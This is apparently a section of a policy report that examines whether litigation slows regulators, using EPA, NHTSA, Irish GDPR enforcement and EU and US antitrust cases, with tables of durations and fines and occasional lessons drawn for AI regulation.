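After the asbestos rule's defeat in court, the EPA did not ban another existing chemical under section 6 before Congress rewrote the section in 2016. This 25-year gap is weaker evidence of avoidance than it looks, because the agency had hardly used section 6, its main power, before the defeat either. By the usual count, it restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals between 1976 and 2016, all before the ruling, and Congress itself had ordered the restrictions on one group, PCBs. The White House also resisted the asbestos rule. Rothschild (2024) traces procedural and political delays, interference by the White House budget office, and a battle between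 that office and the EPA over cost-benefit analysis, all before the rule reached a judge.

The 2016 law allows a partial test, because it removed the "least burdensome" requirement. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported, which fits the view that the court's reading of the old law had held the agency back. But the new law also required the EPA to evaluate chemicals on a schedule, so the agency might have acted even if it still feared the courts. Companies also challenged the new rule in the same court, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), a car industry group, asked to file a brief supporting them.

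### From car safety rules to recalls

Congress set up the forerunner of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1966 to make manufacturers build safer cars, mainly through general rules, some of which would require technology that the industry had no plans to develop. Congress added the power to order recalls of defective cars almost as an afterthought. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing major rules and was recalling cars in large numbers. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, Mashaw and Harfst (1990) blamed this shift on the legal environment rather than on industry pressure or a new idea of the public interest.

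*From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) reports that the federal auto safety agency lost six of the ten rulemaking cases decided between 1968 and 1978, including those on its two most ambitious rules, on antilock brakes and automatic passenger restraints. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, which the agency could not supply because the purpose of the rule was to put the technology on the road for the first time. An AI regulator that ordered a safeguard no developer had yet deployed could run into the same problem. Car manufacturers exploited the agency's weakness in court. One executive reportedly said the industry opposed even minor proposals to "tie them up in so many little things" that the regulators never reached the big ones.

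Recalls, by contrast, rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to over 39 million in 1976–80. The courts let the agency prove a defect by showing more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related part, without showing what caused them or that anyone had been hurt. The agency moved its effort to recalls because it could win those cases, though other work could have saved more lives. The safety benefit of recalls was doubtful, since a 2008 NHTSA survey attributed only 2.4% of accidents to vehicle failure.

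Judges were only one cause of the slowdown in rulemaking at NHTSA. In the early 1970s, one of the agency's rules led to cars that would not start until the driver buckled up. Drivers hated them, and in 1974 Congress passed a law that banned the device and strengthened the agency's recall powers. The Reagan administration's campaign against regulation followed. Mashaw and Harfst call the lull in rulemaking from about 1986 to 2002 "massively over-determined". But the law professor Cary Coglianese told a Senate hearing in 2013 that claims of a slowdown in rules and a surge in recalls do not survive empirical scrutiny. He also challenged how other scholars use the NHTSA history. Mashaw and Harfst reply that broad counts of rules lack a clear standard for how many an agency should produce.

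When the agency returned to rulemaking in the 2000s, it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already fitting, so they had little reason to sue. Between the mid-1980s and 2015, the agency lost only one case over its rules, brought by people who thought a standard was too weak. A count of court cases would make it seem that litigation did not matter in this period.

Recalls are enforcement against a single manufacturer, so in NHTSA's case close court review of its rules pushed the agency towards enforcement. That is mildly encouraging for the AI Office, which enforces duties that legislators have already written. But NHTSA did well at recalls because it had a simple test for a defect that judges accepted, and the AI Act has no settled test yet.

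### Evidence since *Loper Bright*

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended "*Chevron* deference", the 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Courts cited the ruling more than 400 times in its first six months (Craig 2025, *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*). This sudden change in one feature of court review should be a good test of whether agencies become more cautious.

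So far most of the evidence is about judges. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) studies how federal courts have applied the ruling. Agencies won 57% of 91 decisions from roughly the first 14 months, according to a summary of the results in the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*. The comparable figure under *Chevron* was roughly 70%, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), which welcomes the drop as what the ruling was meant to achieve. With 91 decisions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The mix of cases may also have changed, because companies that would once have given up now have a reason to sue.

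Lower win rates would slow agencies only if officials responded to them, and there is little evidence on whether they do. In a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, Professor Deacon asks whether the officials who draft rules are "unbothered" by *Loper Bright*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation objects that Deacon left out the Trump administration's deregulatory programme, which explicitly relies on *Loper Bright*, and that drafters' attitudes are therefore a poor guide to the ruling's importance.

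None of the 11 Interior Department officials Yackee and Yackee interviewed in 2010 thought informal statements could replace formal rules, largely because judges deferred only to formal rules. *Loper Bright* removed much of that advantage, and agencies might respond by writing fewer formal rules or longer ones.

Another 2024 ruling, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, bears more directly on enforcement. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to a jury applies when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil fines. The agency must now seek those fines in court instead of before its own in-house judges, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* explains. The European Commission, by contrast, can still impose a fine itself and defend it in court afterwards.

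Any slowdown in American agencies since 2025 will be hard to attribute to these rulings, because the government was cutting agency staff at the same time. A National Academies workshop on *Loper Bright* considered whether agencies that had lost staff could still respond to the ruling.

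## How long do cross-border GDPR cases take, and how much of the delay is litigation?

European privacy law provides more direct evidence than American rulemaking because its cases are enforcement actions against single companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and lets regulators fine a large company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its main enforcer against technology companies, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), publishes the date and amount of each fine and whether the company has appealed. Those records make it possible to separate the time before a decision from the time in court.

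### The lead authority and the Board

Every EU country has its own data protection authority. When a company handles personal data in several countries, a single lead authority runs the case, usually the one in the country where the company has its main EU office. For many of the largest companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group critical of the DPC, lists Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok among the companies the DPC leads on in its report *5 years* (2023). Luxembourg's authority leads on Amazon. Until the lead authority produces a draft decision, the other authorities can do little except issue urgent temporary orders.

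According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the lead authority next sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, any of which can make a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead authority does not change the draft to meet the objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together and settles it with a binding decision. The lead authority then issues the final decision in its own name and defends it in its own country's courts.

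The DPC may have to defend a fine that it argued against. In 2023 the Board ordered it to impose a €1.2 billion fine on Meta that it had resisted, according to ICCL's *Irish Big Tech enforcement in 2023* (2024). By ICCL's earlier count, the Board had overruled the DPC in six of its eight decisions in EU-wide investigations and demanded tougher action. Only one other national authority had ever been overruled in this way, and only once. ICCL's count excludes "amicable resolutions", the settlements with which the DPC closed 83% of the cross-border complaints it received.

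### How long the Irish cases took

ICCL found that more than half of the Data Protection Commission (DPC) infringement decisions against large technology companies up to the end of 2023 had taken over four years. Most inquiry numbers in the DPC's *Fines*, an official list updated in April 2026, include a year and month that match the opening dates in the DPC's *Decisions* to within about two months. The table draws on this list and adds the two large fines of autumn 2026. A number in the last column means that the company's appeal was still pending in April 2026.

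| Case | Opened | Decided | Months to decision | Fine | Months from decision to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, legal basis for advertising | May 2018 | Dec 2022 | 55 | €390m | 40 |
| WhatsApp, legal basis for using data | May 2018 | Jan 2023 | 56 | €5.5m | 39 |
| Facebook, stolen login tokens | Oct 2018 | Dec 2024 | 74 | €251m | 16 |
| Facebook, 12 data breaches | Nov 2018 | Mar 2022 | 40 | €17m | Paid |
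| WhatsApp, transparency | Dec 2018 | Aug 2021 | 32 | €225m | 56 |
| Twitter, data breach | Jan 2019 | Dec 2020 | 23 | €0.45m | Paid |
| Tinder, users' requests for their data | Jan 2020 | Oct 2026 | 81 | €11m | Appealed later |
| Google, location data | Feb 2020 | Sept 2026 | 79 | €403m | Appealed later |
| Facebook, transfers to the US | Aug 2020 | May 2023 | 33 | €1,200m | 35 |
| Instagram, children's data | Sept 2020 | Sept 2022 | 24 | €405m | 43 |
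| Facebook, leaked user data | Apr 2021 | Nov 2022 | 19 | €265m | 41 |
| TikTok, transfers to China | Sept 2021 | Apr 2025 | 43 | €530m | 12 |

The median case took about three and a half years to reach a decision, and five of the 12 took more than four years. ICCL's share is higher, perhaps because it counted infringement decisions generally and not only fines. The table omits three other large fines, on TikTok, Meta and LinkedIn, because the DPC's list gives no inquiry number for them. It also omits cases that are still open, so the true durations are probably longer.

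In the eight cases with an appeal pending, the DPC took a total of 336 months to reach its decisions, and another 282 months had passed since those decisions by April 2026. Litigation therefore accounted for 46% of the elapsed time, and that share will keep growing until the appeals end. Appeals have roughly doubled the length of a typical case, but they did not cause the years of delay before the decision.

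The delay also makes some decisions less useful. The Google decision of September 2026 concerns what the company did with location data between May 2018 and February 2020, according to Duball's *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*.

### Eight years of the WhatsApp case

The WhatsApp transparency case has spent the longest time in court. It concerns whether WhatsApp told users clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with its parent company, Facebook. Most of the dates below come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by WhatsApp Ireland against Binding Decision 1/2021* (2026).

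| Date | Event | Months since the inquiry opened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2018 | The DPC opens its inquiry | 0 |
| December 2020 | The DPC sends its draft to the other authorities | 24 |
| 20 August 2021 | After a binding decision by the Board, the DPC fines WhatsApp €225 million | 32 |
| 7 December 2022 | The General Court dismisses WhatsApp's action against the Board as inadmissible | 48 |
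| 10 February 2026 | The Court of Justice overturns that order and sends the case back | 86 |

The case took 32 months to reach a fine, including eight months of dispute among the authorities. The Court of Justice ruled 54 months after the fine, so nearly two thirds of the time up to its ruling came after the fine.

In those 54 months the EU courts decided only that WhatsApp was entitled to bring its case. The General Court had held that the Board's decision was an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision, in an Irish court. De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges* explains that the Court of Justice disagreed because the Board's decision bound the DPC and left it no discretion on the points the Board had settled, and so directly affected WhatsApp. The General Court must now decide whether WhatsApp broke the law.

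WhatsApp won this point, so its action was not mere stalling. The ruling also settles the point for later cases. But it allows a company to contest one fine through two actions, one against the Board's decision in Luxembourg and one against the DPC's in Dublin, as WhatsApp has done.

The case also delayed others. The DPC has said that many of its fines depend on it, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). In one of Meta's appeals, the High Court in Dublin agreed to adjourn that appeal to wait for the EU courts. Echo Live's *Meta challenge over €265m fines* reports that the judge expected a short wait because the EU courts might well resolve the case quickly. The DPC objected to the adjournment, and in May 2025 the Court of Appeal overturned what appears to be the same order, holding that judges should pause such appeals only sparingly.

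### Why the fines are still unpaid

Ireland's DPC must ask the Circuit Court to confirm a data protection fine even if the company doesn't appeal. Once the court confirms the fine, the DPC sends a payment notice and the company has 28 days to pay. An appeal, however weak its grounds, automatically stops the DPC from collecting anything until the appeal is over.

| Year | Fines imposed | Collected from that year's fines by April 2026 | Received during the year |
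|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €0.79m | €0.79m | €0.08m |
| 2021 | €225.3m | €0.26m | €0.80m |
| 2022 | €1,077.6m | €17.6m | €17m |
| 2023 | €1,551.8m | €1.28m | €0.82m |
| 2024 | €652.1m | €0.04m | €0.58m |
| 2025 | €530.8m | €0.13m | €0.13m |
| Total | €4,038.3m | €20.1m | €19.4m |

The first two columns of figures are totals from the DPC's list. The last column comes from the Irish Times, which describes the sums as payments towards fines imposed in the same year. The sums are consistent with the DPC's list only if they are all the money received that year, whenever the fines were imposed, because the list marks every 2020 fine as collected.

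By September, the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, including the Google fine, but had collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Meta's €17 million fine for 12 data breaches makes up about 85% of the amount collected.

Technology companies had appealed against 11 of the 13 fines listed for them in April 2026. The list shows one appeal among the 22 fines on other organisations, which were mostly public bodies, charities and Irish companies. Google has since gone to court as well (*Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, The Irish Times, 2026), and so has Tinder's owner, within about five weeks of the decision (*Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, The Irish Times, 2026).

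This is the clearest effect of litigation capacity in the Irish record, though the size of the fine matters too. A council has little reason to spend €100,000 on lawyers to contest a €50,000 fine. But a large company that keeps €1.2 billion for another year earns €36 million at 3% interest, unless the court later adds interest to the fine. It can therefore gain by appealing even if it expects to lose.

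### Orders to change conduct

The DPC's orders matter more for safety than its fines, because a continuing breach does more harm than an unpaid fine. An appeal suspends an order only if the court grants a stay, as it did for TikTok.

In April 2025 the DPC found that TikTok had allowed staff in China to access European users' data without ensuring protection equivalent to the EU's. It ordered TikTok to comply within six months and to suspend the transfers if it did not. TikTok told the High Court that complying would force it to relocate thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars, and that it could not reverse these steps if it won its appeal. On 13 November 2025 the court stayed both orders. RTÉ reports that the court considered the risk to users limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok would be nearly impossible to quantify. In return, TikTok had to give users more information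 about the transfers and help get the appeal heard quickly.

The DPC appealed against the stay, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it on 30 April 2026. The judges held that Irish law, not EU law, supplies the test for a stay, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok*. *Raising the Bar*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, describes the Irish test as a "strong case" test, which is harder for a company to meet than the arguable case that EU courts require.

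On 3 June 2026, the High Court ruled on the main appeal, upholding the DPC's findings that TikTok had broken the law but telling the DPC to reconsider the order to suspend transfers. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that TikTok could keep moving the data in the meantime and that the €530 million fine survived. The court delivered a separate judgment on the fine on 30 June, the day that report appeared. The DPC said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue fresh sanctions (Halpin, *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*).

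A company that had lost on the law was thus still free to continue the conduct 14 months after the decision. But the High Court ruled on the merits of TikTok's case in only 13 months, while the EU courts had not ruled on the merits of WhatsApp's after 54 months. The condition that TikTok press on with its appeal probably shortened the case.

If a regulator ordered a frontier AI company to withdraw its main model, the company could make TikTok's argument about irreversible cost, though EU judges would apply the EU's own test. The outcome would depend on how severe the judges thought the risk was. TikTok won its stay partly because the High Court thought the harm to users was small.

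TikTok also delayed the regulator without going to court. It told the DPC throughout the inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China. In April 2025 it admitted that it had found some there two months earlier, and in July the DPC opened a second inquiry.

### What held up the decisions

Companies can sue during an investigation as well as after it. In 2018 a user asked Meta for their data, and Meta refused. The DPC did not issue its preliminary draft decision until October 2025. Meta challenged the draft in court that December, before any final decision, and argued that a single complaint could not lead to measures covering all users. In what appears to be the same case, the High Court rejected that argument in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026). The challenge took about five months, in a dispute that had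 lasted about eight years.

An earlier challenge caused a longer delay. Facebook went to court in September 2020 over the preliminary draft in the inquiry into its data transfers to the United States, and the inquiry stopped until Facebook lost in May 2021. The pause accounts for about eight of the 33 months before the decision, or only about a quarter of the time.

Fear of Meta's lawyers doesn't explain the pattern either. The DPC decided the leaked-data case against Facebook in 19 months and the login-token case in 74, although the company, its resources and the courts were the same. The cases may have differed in difficulty, but if the DPC were slow mainly because it faced a rich opponent, it should have been slow in both.

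The DPC has also been slow against organisations that barely resisted. For the 21 fines on other organisations with available opening dates, the median time to a decision was 24 months, against about 42 for the technology companies. But four of the 21 took more than five years. City of Dublin Education and Training Board accepted every finding in the draft decision, apologised and paid without appealing, and its case still took 71 months. Maynooth University's took 64 months and the University of Limerick's 77.

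In October 2019, the DPC opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. Its investigators finished their reports in March 2021, but it did not issue a draft decision until December 2025. It published the final decision in June 2026, more than seven years after the attack (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The 57-month gap between the reports and the draft suggests that the case was waiting for someone to work on it. If the DPC had been over-preparing the case, there would more likely have been a steady stream of further requests and reports.

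These domestic cases point to a shortage of staff or a choice of priorities. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29 million. It received 16,160 new cases that year, 45% more than in 2024, and closed 11,734. ICCL doubted in 2023 that money was the main problem, because the Irish budget was already among the five largest in Europe. But Ireland supervises far more of the largest companies than its neighbours, so comparing budgets alone understates the strain on the DPC.

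Priorities also seem to have mattered. New commissioners took over in February 2024, and in April 2026 one of them said that the DPC aimed to finish its "legacy" cases that year, according to MLex's *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says*. Since the change in leadership, the DPC has decided the login-token, Google and Tinder cases, along with most of the oldest domestic ones, while reporting a rise in lawsuits from companies. If fear of litigation had been the main cause of delay, that rise should have slowed these decisions. The DPC's staff also grew at about the same time as its leadership changed, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

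Disagreement among authorities explains some of the gap between technology cases and the rest. In the WhatsApp case the dispute stage took eight months, nearly half of the 18-month difference between the two medians. Disagreement can also add work afterwards. In December 2022 the Board told the DPC to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data. The DPC sued, arguing that the Board had no power to order this, and lost in January 2025.

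The DPC can be slow even when other authorities agree with it. It decided the TikTok transfers case by consensus with them, but the decision took 43 months. A 2025 EU regulation sets time limits for cross-border cases, which should shorten the slowest ones.

Extra preparation is the hardest cause to rule out. It could explain whatever part of the 18-month difference is not due to the dispute procedure or the greater complexity of the technology cases. The DPC had good reason to be careful, because nobody knew how closely an Irish court would examine its decisions. LinkedIn appealed against its €310 million fine in November 2024. Before hearing the appeal, the High Court had to settle what kind of appeal the law allows, which standard of review applies and whether a company can introduce new evidence.

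The court gave its answers in April 2026. *DPC Enforcement Update*, from the Irish law firm ByrneWallace Shields, reports that a company can contest both the finding of a breach and the fine in a single set of proceedings. Both LinkedIn and the DPC appealed, and in October the Supreme Court agreed to take the case directly (Colliander, 2026, *Linkedins 3,5 miljardersböter prövas direkt i högsta instans*). The standard of review for an Irish fine is therefore still unsettled eight years after the GDPR took effect. The problem is as much unclear law as litigation, and it affects every case in which the DPC expects an appeal.

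The milder penalties that the DPC proposed in its early cases also have more than one possible explanation. The DPC may have feared losing in court, or it may have been reluctant to burden companies that employ thousands of people in Ireland. The Board's interventions show that other regulators wanted harsher penalties, but they don't reveal the DPC's reasons.

### The same companies in France and Luxembourg

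A better test is to compare regulators in different countries that face the same companies, because the companies' litigation capacity is then roughly constant. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy group NOYB filed complaints about Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, accusing each of forcing users to consent. France's authority, the CNIL, kept the Google complaint because it judged that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data. The other three went to Ireland.

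The CNIL fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the complaint, and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020. The DPC decided the other three complaints in December 2022 and January 2023, after 55 or 56 months, and the appeals were still pending in April 2026. Google could afford to litigate as hard as Meta could, so the difference in speed must come mainly from the regulators and their procedures. The CNIL did not have to submit its draft decision to the dispute procedure, and it chose a fairly narrow case about transparency and consent.

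French law also shortens the time in court. A company that contests a CNIL fine goes straight to the highest administrative court, whose judgment ends the case within France. The Google case spent 17 months there. In Ireland, a case can pass through the High Court, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court, and the judges can refer questions to the EU Court of Justice along the way.

France has not always been so fast. French rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, come from a separate EU law without a lead authority, so the CNIL can act alone against companies based in Ireland. In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million over cookies and advertisements placed among users' emails in Gmail. The European Data Protection Board's notice *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* classes this as a national case. NOYB had complained about the Gmail advertisements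 in August 2022, so the decision took three years, not much less than the Irish median. The CNIL also gave Google six months to change its practices, according to Reuters' *France hits Google with $381 million fine for consumer protection failures* (2025).

Luxembourg resembles Ireland more closely. Its authority fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, 38 months after a French digital rights group complained. Amazon sued, and the administrative tribunal upheld the fine in March 2025, 44 months after it was imposed, in a ruling that Amazon could still appeal. A well-funded appeal against a very large fine therefore took years outside Ireland too. Ireland stands out more for the cases that took five to seven years to reach a decision.

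### The regulator's reply

The DPC answers critics of its unpaid fines by pointing out that it cannot legally collect a fine while an appeal is pending. It told the Irish Times that it regarded none of its fines as uncollectable. By setting a target on speed for 2026, the commissioner in effect admitted that some cases had waited too long.

The DPC's broader defence is that decisions are only part of its work. Its annual report describes early contact with companies as a way to prevent breaches "before they occur", and such contact can change a product sooner than a formal decision would. The DPC recorded 1,222 of these engagements in 2025, 498 of them with multinational technology companies. It also closed 208 cross-border complaints that year, up from 145 in 2024, including 163 by amicable resolution.

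ICCL replies that the Board's guidelines advise against amicable resolutions for repeat offenders or for matters likely to affect many people. The DPC's claim may well be true of some products, but the annual report mostly counts meetings and closed complaints. It does not show how many products companies changed as a result, or how quickly.

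## What do antitrust cases against large technology firms show?

The largest Irish fines are still under appeal, so the total length of those cases is unknown. Competition law has a longer record, with finished cases and some of the same defendants. Google's dispute with the European Commission, for example, dates back to 2010.

EU competition law has two main rules. Article 101 TFEU bans agreements that restrict competition, such as cartels, and Article 102 bans companies from abusing a dominant position. The Commission investigates and decides cases, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Appeals go to the same two EU courts that would hear a model provider's challenge to an AI Act fine.

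### Four European cases

| Case | Opened | Decided | Final ruling | Months with the Commission | Months in court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Oct 2000 | May 2009 | Oct 2024 | 103 | 185 | €1.06bn fine annulled |
| Google Shopping | Nov 2010 | June 2017 | Sept 2024 | 79 | 86 | €2.42bn fine upheld |
| Google Android | Apr 2015 | July 2018 | July 2026 | 39 | 95 | €4.34bn fine cut to €4.13bn |
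| Qualcomm | July 2015 | Jan 2018 | June 2022 | 30 | 53 | €997m fine annulled |

The Commission accused Intel of paying computer makers to avoid chips from its rival AMD, and Qualcomm of paying Apple to use only Qualcomm chips. In the Shopping case, Google favoured its own price-comparison service in search results. The Android case concerned contracts that required phone makers to install Google Search and the Chrome browser (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026).

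The table uses the date the Commission formally opened proceedings as the opening date for every case except Intel. For Intel it uses the date of AMD's complaint, because the formal opening came almost seven years later. Formal dates make the Commission look faster than it was. For instance, the Commission received the first complaint about Google's shopping results a year before it formally opened proceedings.

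The Commission had these four cases for a total of 251 months and the courts had them for 419, or 63% of the combined time. The courts' share is lower in the Irish cases, at 46%, but those appeals are unfinished.

Courts and the Commission are responsible for some of the time that cases spend in court. The Android case spent just over four years in the General Court and just under four in the Court of Justice, and much of that time depended on how fast the judges worked. Intel's case went through both courts twice. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017 because the General Court had not examined Intel's evidence that its rebates could not have driven out an equally efficient rival. The General Court annulled the fine in January 2022, and the Commission's unsuccessful appeal took up the last 33 of the 185 months.

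The dispute continued because part of the original decision had survived. In 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for the conduct that part covered. The General Court reduced the fine to about €237 million in December 2025, 25 years after AMD complained.

### Why a decision takes four years or more

Companies other than large technology firms also wait a long time for a decision. The European Court of Auditors found that antitrust investigations took about four years on average from the registration of a case, and that several took up to eight.

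The Commission paid for a study of its past decisions to support its 2024 evaluation of its antitrust procedure. In *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004*, Steppe, Devroe and colleagues (2024) measured how long cases took from the first complaint or investigative step, whichever came earlier. Across 190 decisions between 2004 and 2022, the average was 4.5 years and the median 4.0. Decisions that banned an abuse of dominance took 5.6 years on average.

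Their figures also give a rough estimate of how much time a company's resistance adds before the decision. The Commission took 4.6 years on average in cartel cases that companies contested in full, and 4.3 years in cases where they settled by admitting the cartel in return for a lower fine. Settling therefore saved about four months. Companies usually settle only after the Commission has gathered most of its evidence, so confessing earlier might save more. Still, even settled cases took over four years, so the procedure is slow for reasons other than the company's legal resistance.

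The auditors blamed both sides for the delays. Some companies systematically asked for longer deadlines, and some answered requests for information four to eight months late, or even a year and a half late. Others prolonged their cases by offering commitments that would not have solved the problem. The Commission's staff numbers had barely changed over a decade, while its cases had grown more legally complex and involved more data.

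Merger control is a useful comparison because the same department handles it. In all 13 proposed mergers that the auditors sampled, the Commission met its legal deadlines, which start at 25 working days for a first review. Many merging companies are as rich as the defendants in antitrust cases. But EU law sets no deadline for antitrust decisions, so the department can postpone those cases when it is short of staff. Merging companies also want a quick answer because they cannot complete the deal until the Commission decides, whereas a company under investigation for abuse usually gains from delay. Both the deadlines and the companies' incentives may explain the difference in speed.

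The Commission's evaluation also raised concerns about speed, as MLex reported in *EU antitrust procedures need to speed up, according to internal analysis* (2024). The evaluation found the access-to-file procedure, which lets the accused company see the evidence, inadequate for investigations in the digital age. This stage takes longer when there are more documents, and technology companies have a great many.

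Steppe and colleagues also interviewed lawyers, most of whom had represented companies in Commission cases. Of the 169 who answered a question about duration, two thirds thought proceedings were too long. About 17% attributed this to complicated cases and markets, and 9% thought more resources would help. About 7% warned against speeding up proceedings with shallower analysis, because companies could then challenge the decision and cause further delay. This warning is what the over-preparation argument predicts and comes from people who would bring the challenges, though few of them raised it.

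### Did the prospect of court shape which cases the Commission took?

*The evolution of EU antitrust policy* (Ibáñez Colomo and Kalintiri, 2020) classifies every formal antitrust decision the European Commission made from 1966 through 2017. It finds that enforcement moved towards the core and the outer boundaries of the law, and away from the cases in between. Enforcement also became "policy-driven rather than law-driven", which suggests that the Commission came to choose cases more for their effect on markets and less to develop legal rules.

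Fear of losing in court could explain half of this pattern. It would lead a regulator to concentrate on the core, where practices such as price-fixing are plainly illegal, and to avoid the boundaries, where nobody is sure what judges will decide, unless it could end such cases without going to court. Commitments made that possible, as the next part of this section describes.

But the counts alone can't establish the Commission's motives. Until 2004, companies notified many of their agreements to the Commission for clearance, so its workload depended partly on what they submitted. Once the EU abolished notification, the Commission was free to choose its cases, and its choices could have changed even if it had never lost in court.

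Merger control again provides better evidence. In 2002 the General Court annulled three of the Commission's merger prohibitions within five months, criticising the economic evidence each time. The Commission had prohibited 18 mergers by the end of 2001, five of them that year. From 2002 to 2006 it prohibited one. It also appointed a chief economist and set up panels of officials to challenge a team's case before the company's lawyers could.

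The defeats probably made the Commission more cautious, although companies also proposed over a third fewer mergers in 2003 than in 2001. The caution affected which mergers the Commission blocked. It did not delay decisions, because merger deadlines still applied, so a measure of speed alone would have missed the effect.

The auditors' yearly figures imply that the Commission won fully or partly in about 86% of the 901 competition cases that EU judges decided from 2010 to 2019. This record could reflect competence or a habit of bringing only safe cases. The Google cases are evidence against the second explanation, because the Commission twice imposed a record antitrust fine on one of the richest companies in the world.

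### How commitments changed the mix

The EU's first antitrust procedure law, from 1962, did not let the Commission make a company's promises binding, so the Commission made informal agreements. In 1984, for example, IBM promised to give rivals technical information about its mainframe computers, and the Commission suspended its case. Regulation 1/2003, which has applied since May 2004, lets the Commission make such promises binding and fine companies that break them.

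Commitments soon became the usual way to end an abuse case. Steppe and colleagues counted 26 commitment decisions and 18 prohibitions under Article 102 through 2022. They counted 25 commitment decisions and 144 prohibitions under Article 101, where most cases are cartels, for which the Commission does not accept commitments.

| | Commitment decisions | Prohibition decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to decision, abuse cases | 4.0 years | 5.6 years |
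| Average length, all cases | 31 pages | 115 pages |
| Share that somebody challenged in court | 12% | 60% |

All the challenges to commitment decisions came from third parties, since a company has little reason to challenge commitments it offered itself. The courts also review these decisions less strictly. In *Alrosa* (2010), a case about a diamond producer, the Court of Justice held that the Commission need only check that the commitments meet its concerns and that the company has not offered less burdensome ones that would also meet them.

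The comparison exaggerates the time that commitments save before a decision, because companies choose which cases to settle. In recent technology cases, the Commission accepted commitments from Amazon on its use of rival sellers' data after 41 months, from Apple on iPhone payments after 49, and from Microsoft on its Teams software after 26. It had taken 39 months to ban Google's Android contracts and 30 to fine Qualcomm. The commitments mainly avoided the years in court that would have followed a ban or fine.

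Failed settlement talks can add more time to a case than a successful deal saves. The Commission invited Google to propose a solution in the Shopping case in May 2012, and the company made several offers over the next two years. The competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, was ready to accept one in early 2014, but complainants and other politicians objected, and he withdrew his support that September. His successor, Margrethe Vestager, took office in November and ended the stalemate by sending Google formal charges in April 2015. The period from the invitation to the charges took up 35 of the 79 months the Commission spent on the case, partly because Google could keep making offers and partly because the Commission was willing to keep considering them.

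Commitments also need someone to check them. In 2009 Microsoft promised to show Windows users in Europe a screen on which they could choose a web browser. From May 2011 to July 2012 it failed to show the screen to about 15 million people. The European Commission, which had relied on Microsoft's own compliance reports, learned of the failure from others and fined the company €561 million in 2013. An AI developer that promised to run safety tests on its models could also break its promise without the regulator noticing.

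Commitment decisions also make later cases harder. They leave open whether the conduct was illegal, so the next company to do something similar can still argue that it is legal. The Commission relied on commitments most in abuse-of-dominance cases, where the law was least settled. Some of the uncertainty that slows it today may therefore come from its own earlier commitment decisions.

### The American cases

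American antitrust enforcers can investigate a company but usually have to prove their case to a judge before they can change anything. The judge decides whether the company broke the law and, if so, chooses a remedy. For cases still under way, the table counts time up to 5 December 2026.

| Case | Filed | Ruling on whether the company broke the law | Months to that ruling | Latest status | Months since filing |
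|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Jan 1969 | None | None | Government dropped the case in Jan 1982 | 156 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Apr 2000, mostly yes | 23 | Appeals court approved a settlement in June 2004 | 73 |
| Google search | Oct 2020 | Aug 2024, yes | 46 | Both sides have appealed | 73 |
| Meta | Dec 2020 | Nov 2025, no | 59 | Government has appealed | 72 |
| Google advertising technology | Jan 2023 | Apr 2025, mostly yes | 27 | Judge refused a break-up in Sept 2026 | 46 |

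American agencies investigated Google's search business and Meta for roughly a year to a year and a half before suing, while the European Commission took years over similar questions. The likely reason is that an American agency can keep collecting evidence after it sues, whereas the Commission has to put its full reasoning into a decision that judges then review closely. If fear of court alone determined speed, the American agencies should have been slower, because American judges hear the whole case for themselves, which is the most intensive form of review.

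The work still has to happen, and in the United States much of it happens in court. The case against IBM is the extreme example. The government filed it on the last working day of President Johnson's administration, but the trial did not begin until 1975. After about 700 trial days, the Reagan administration dropped the case as "without merit". IBM's lawyers contested everything, but the government also prolonged the case by putting the company's whole business on trial, and it took almost three years to present its side.

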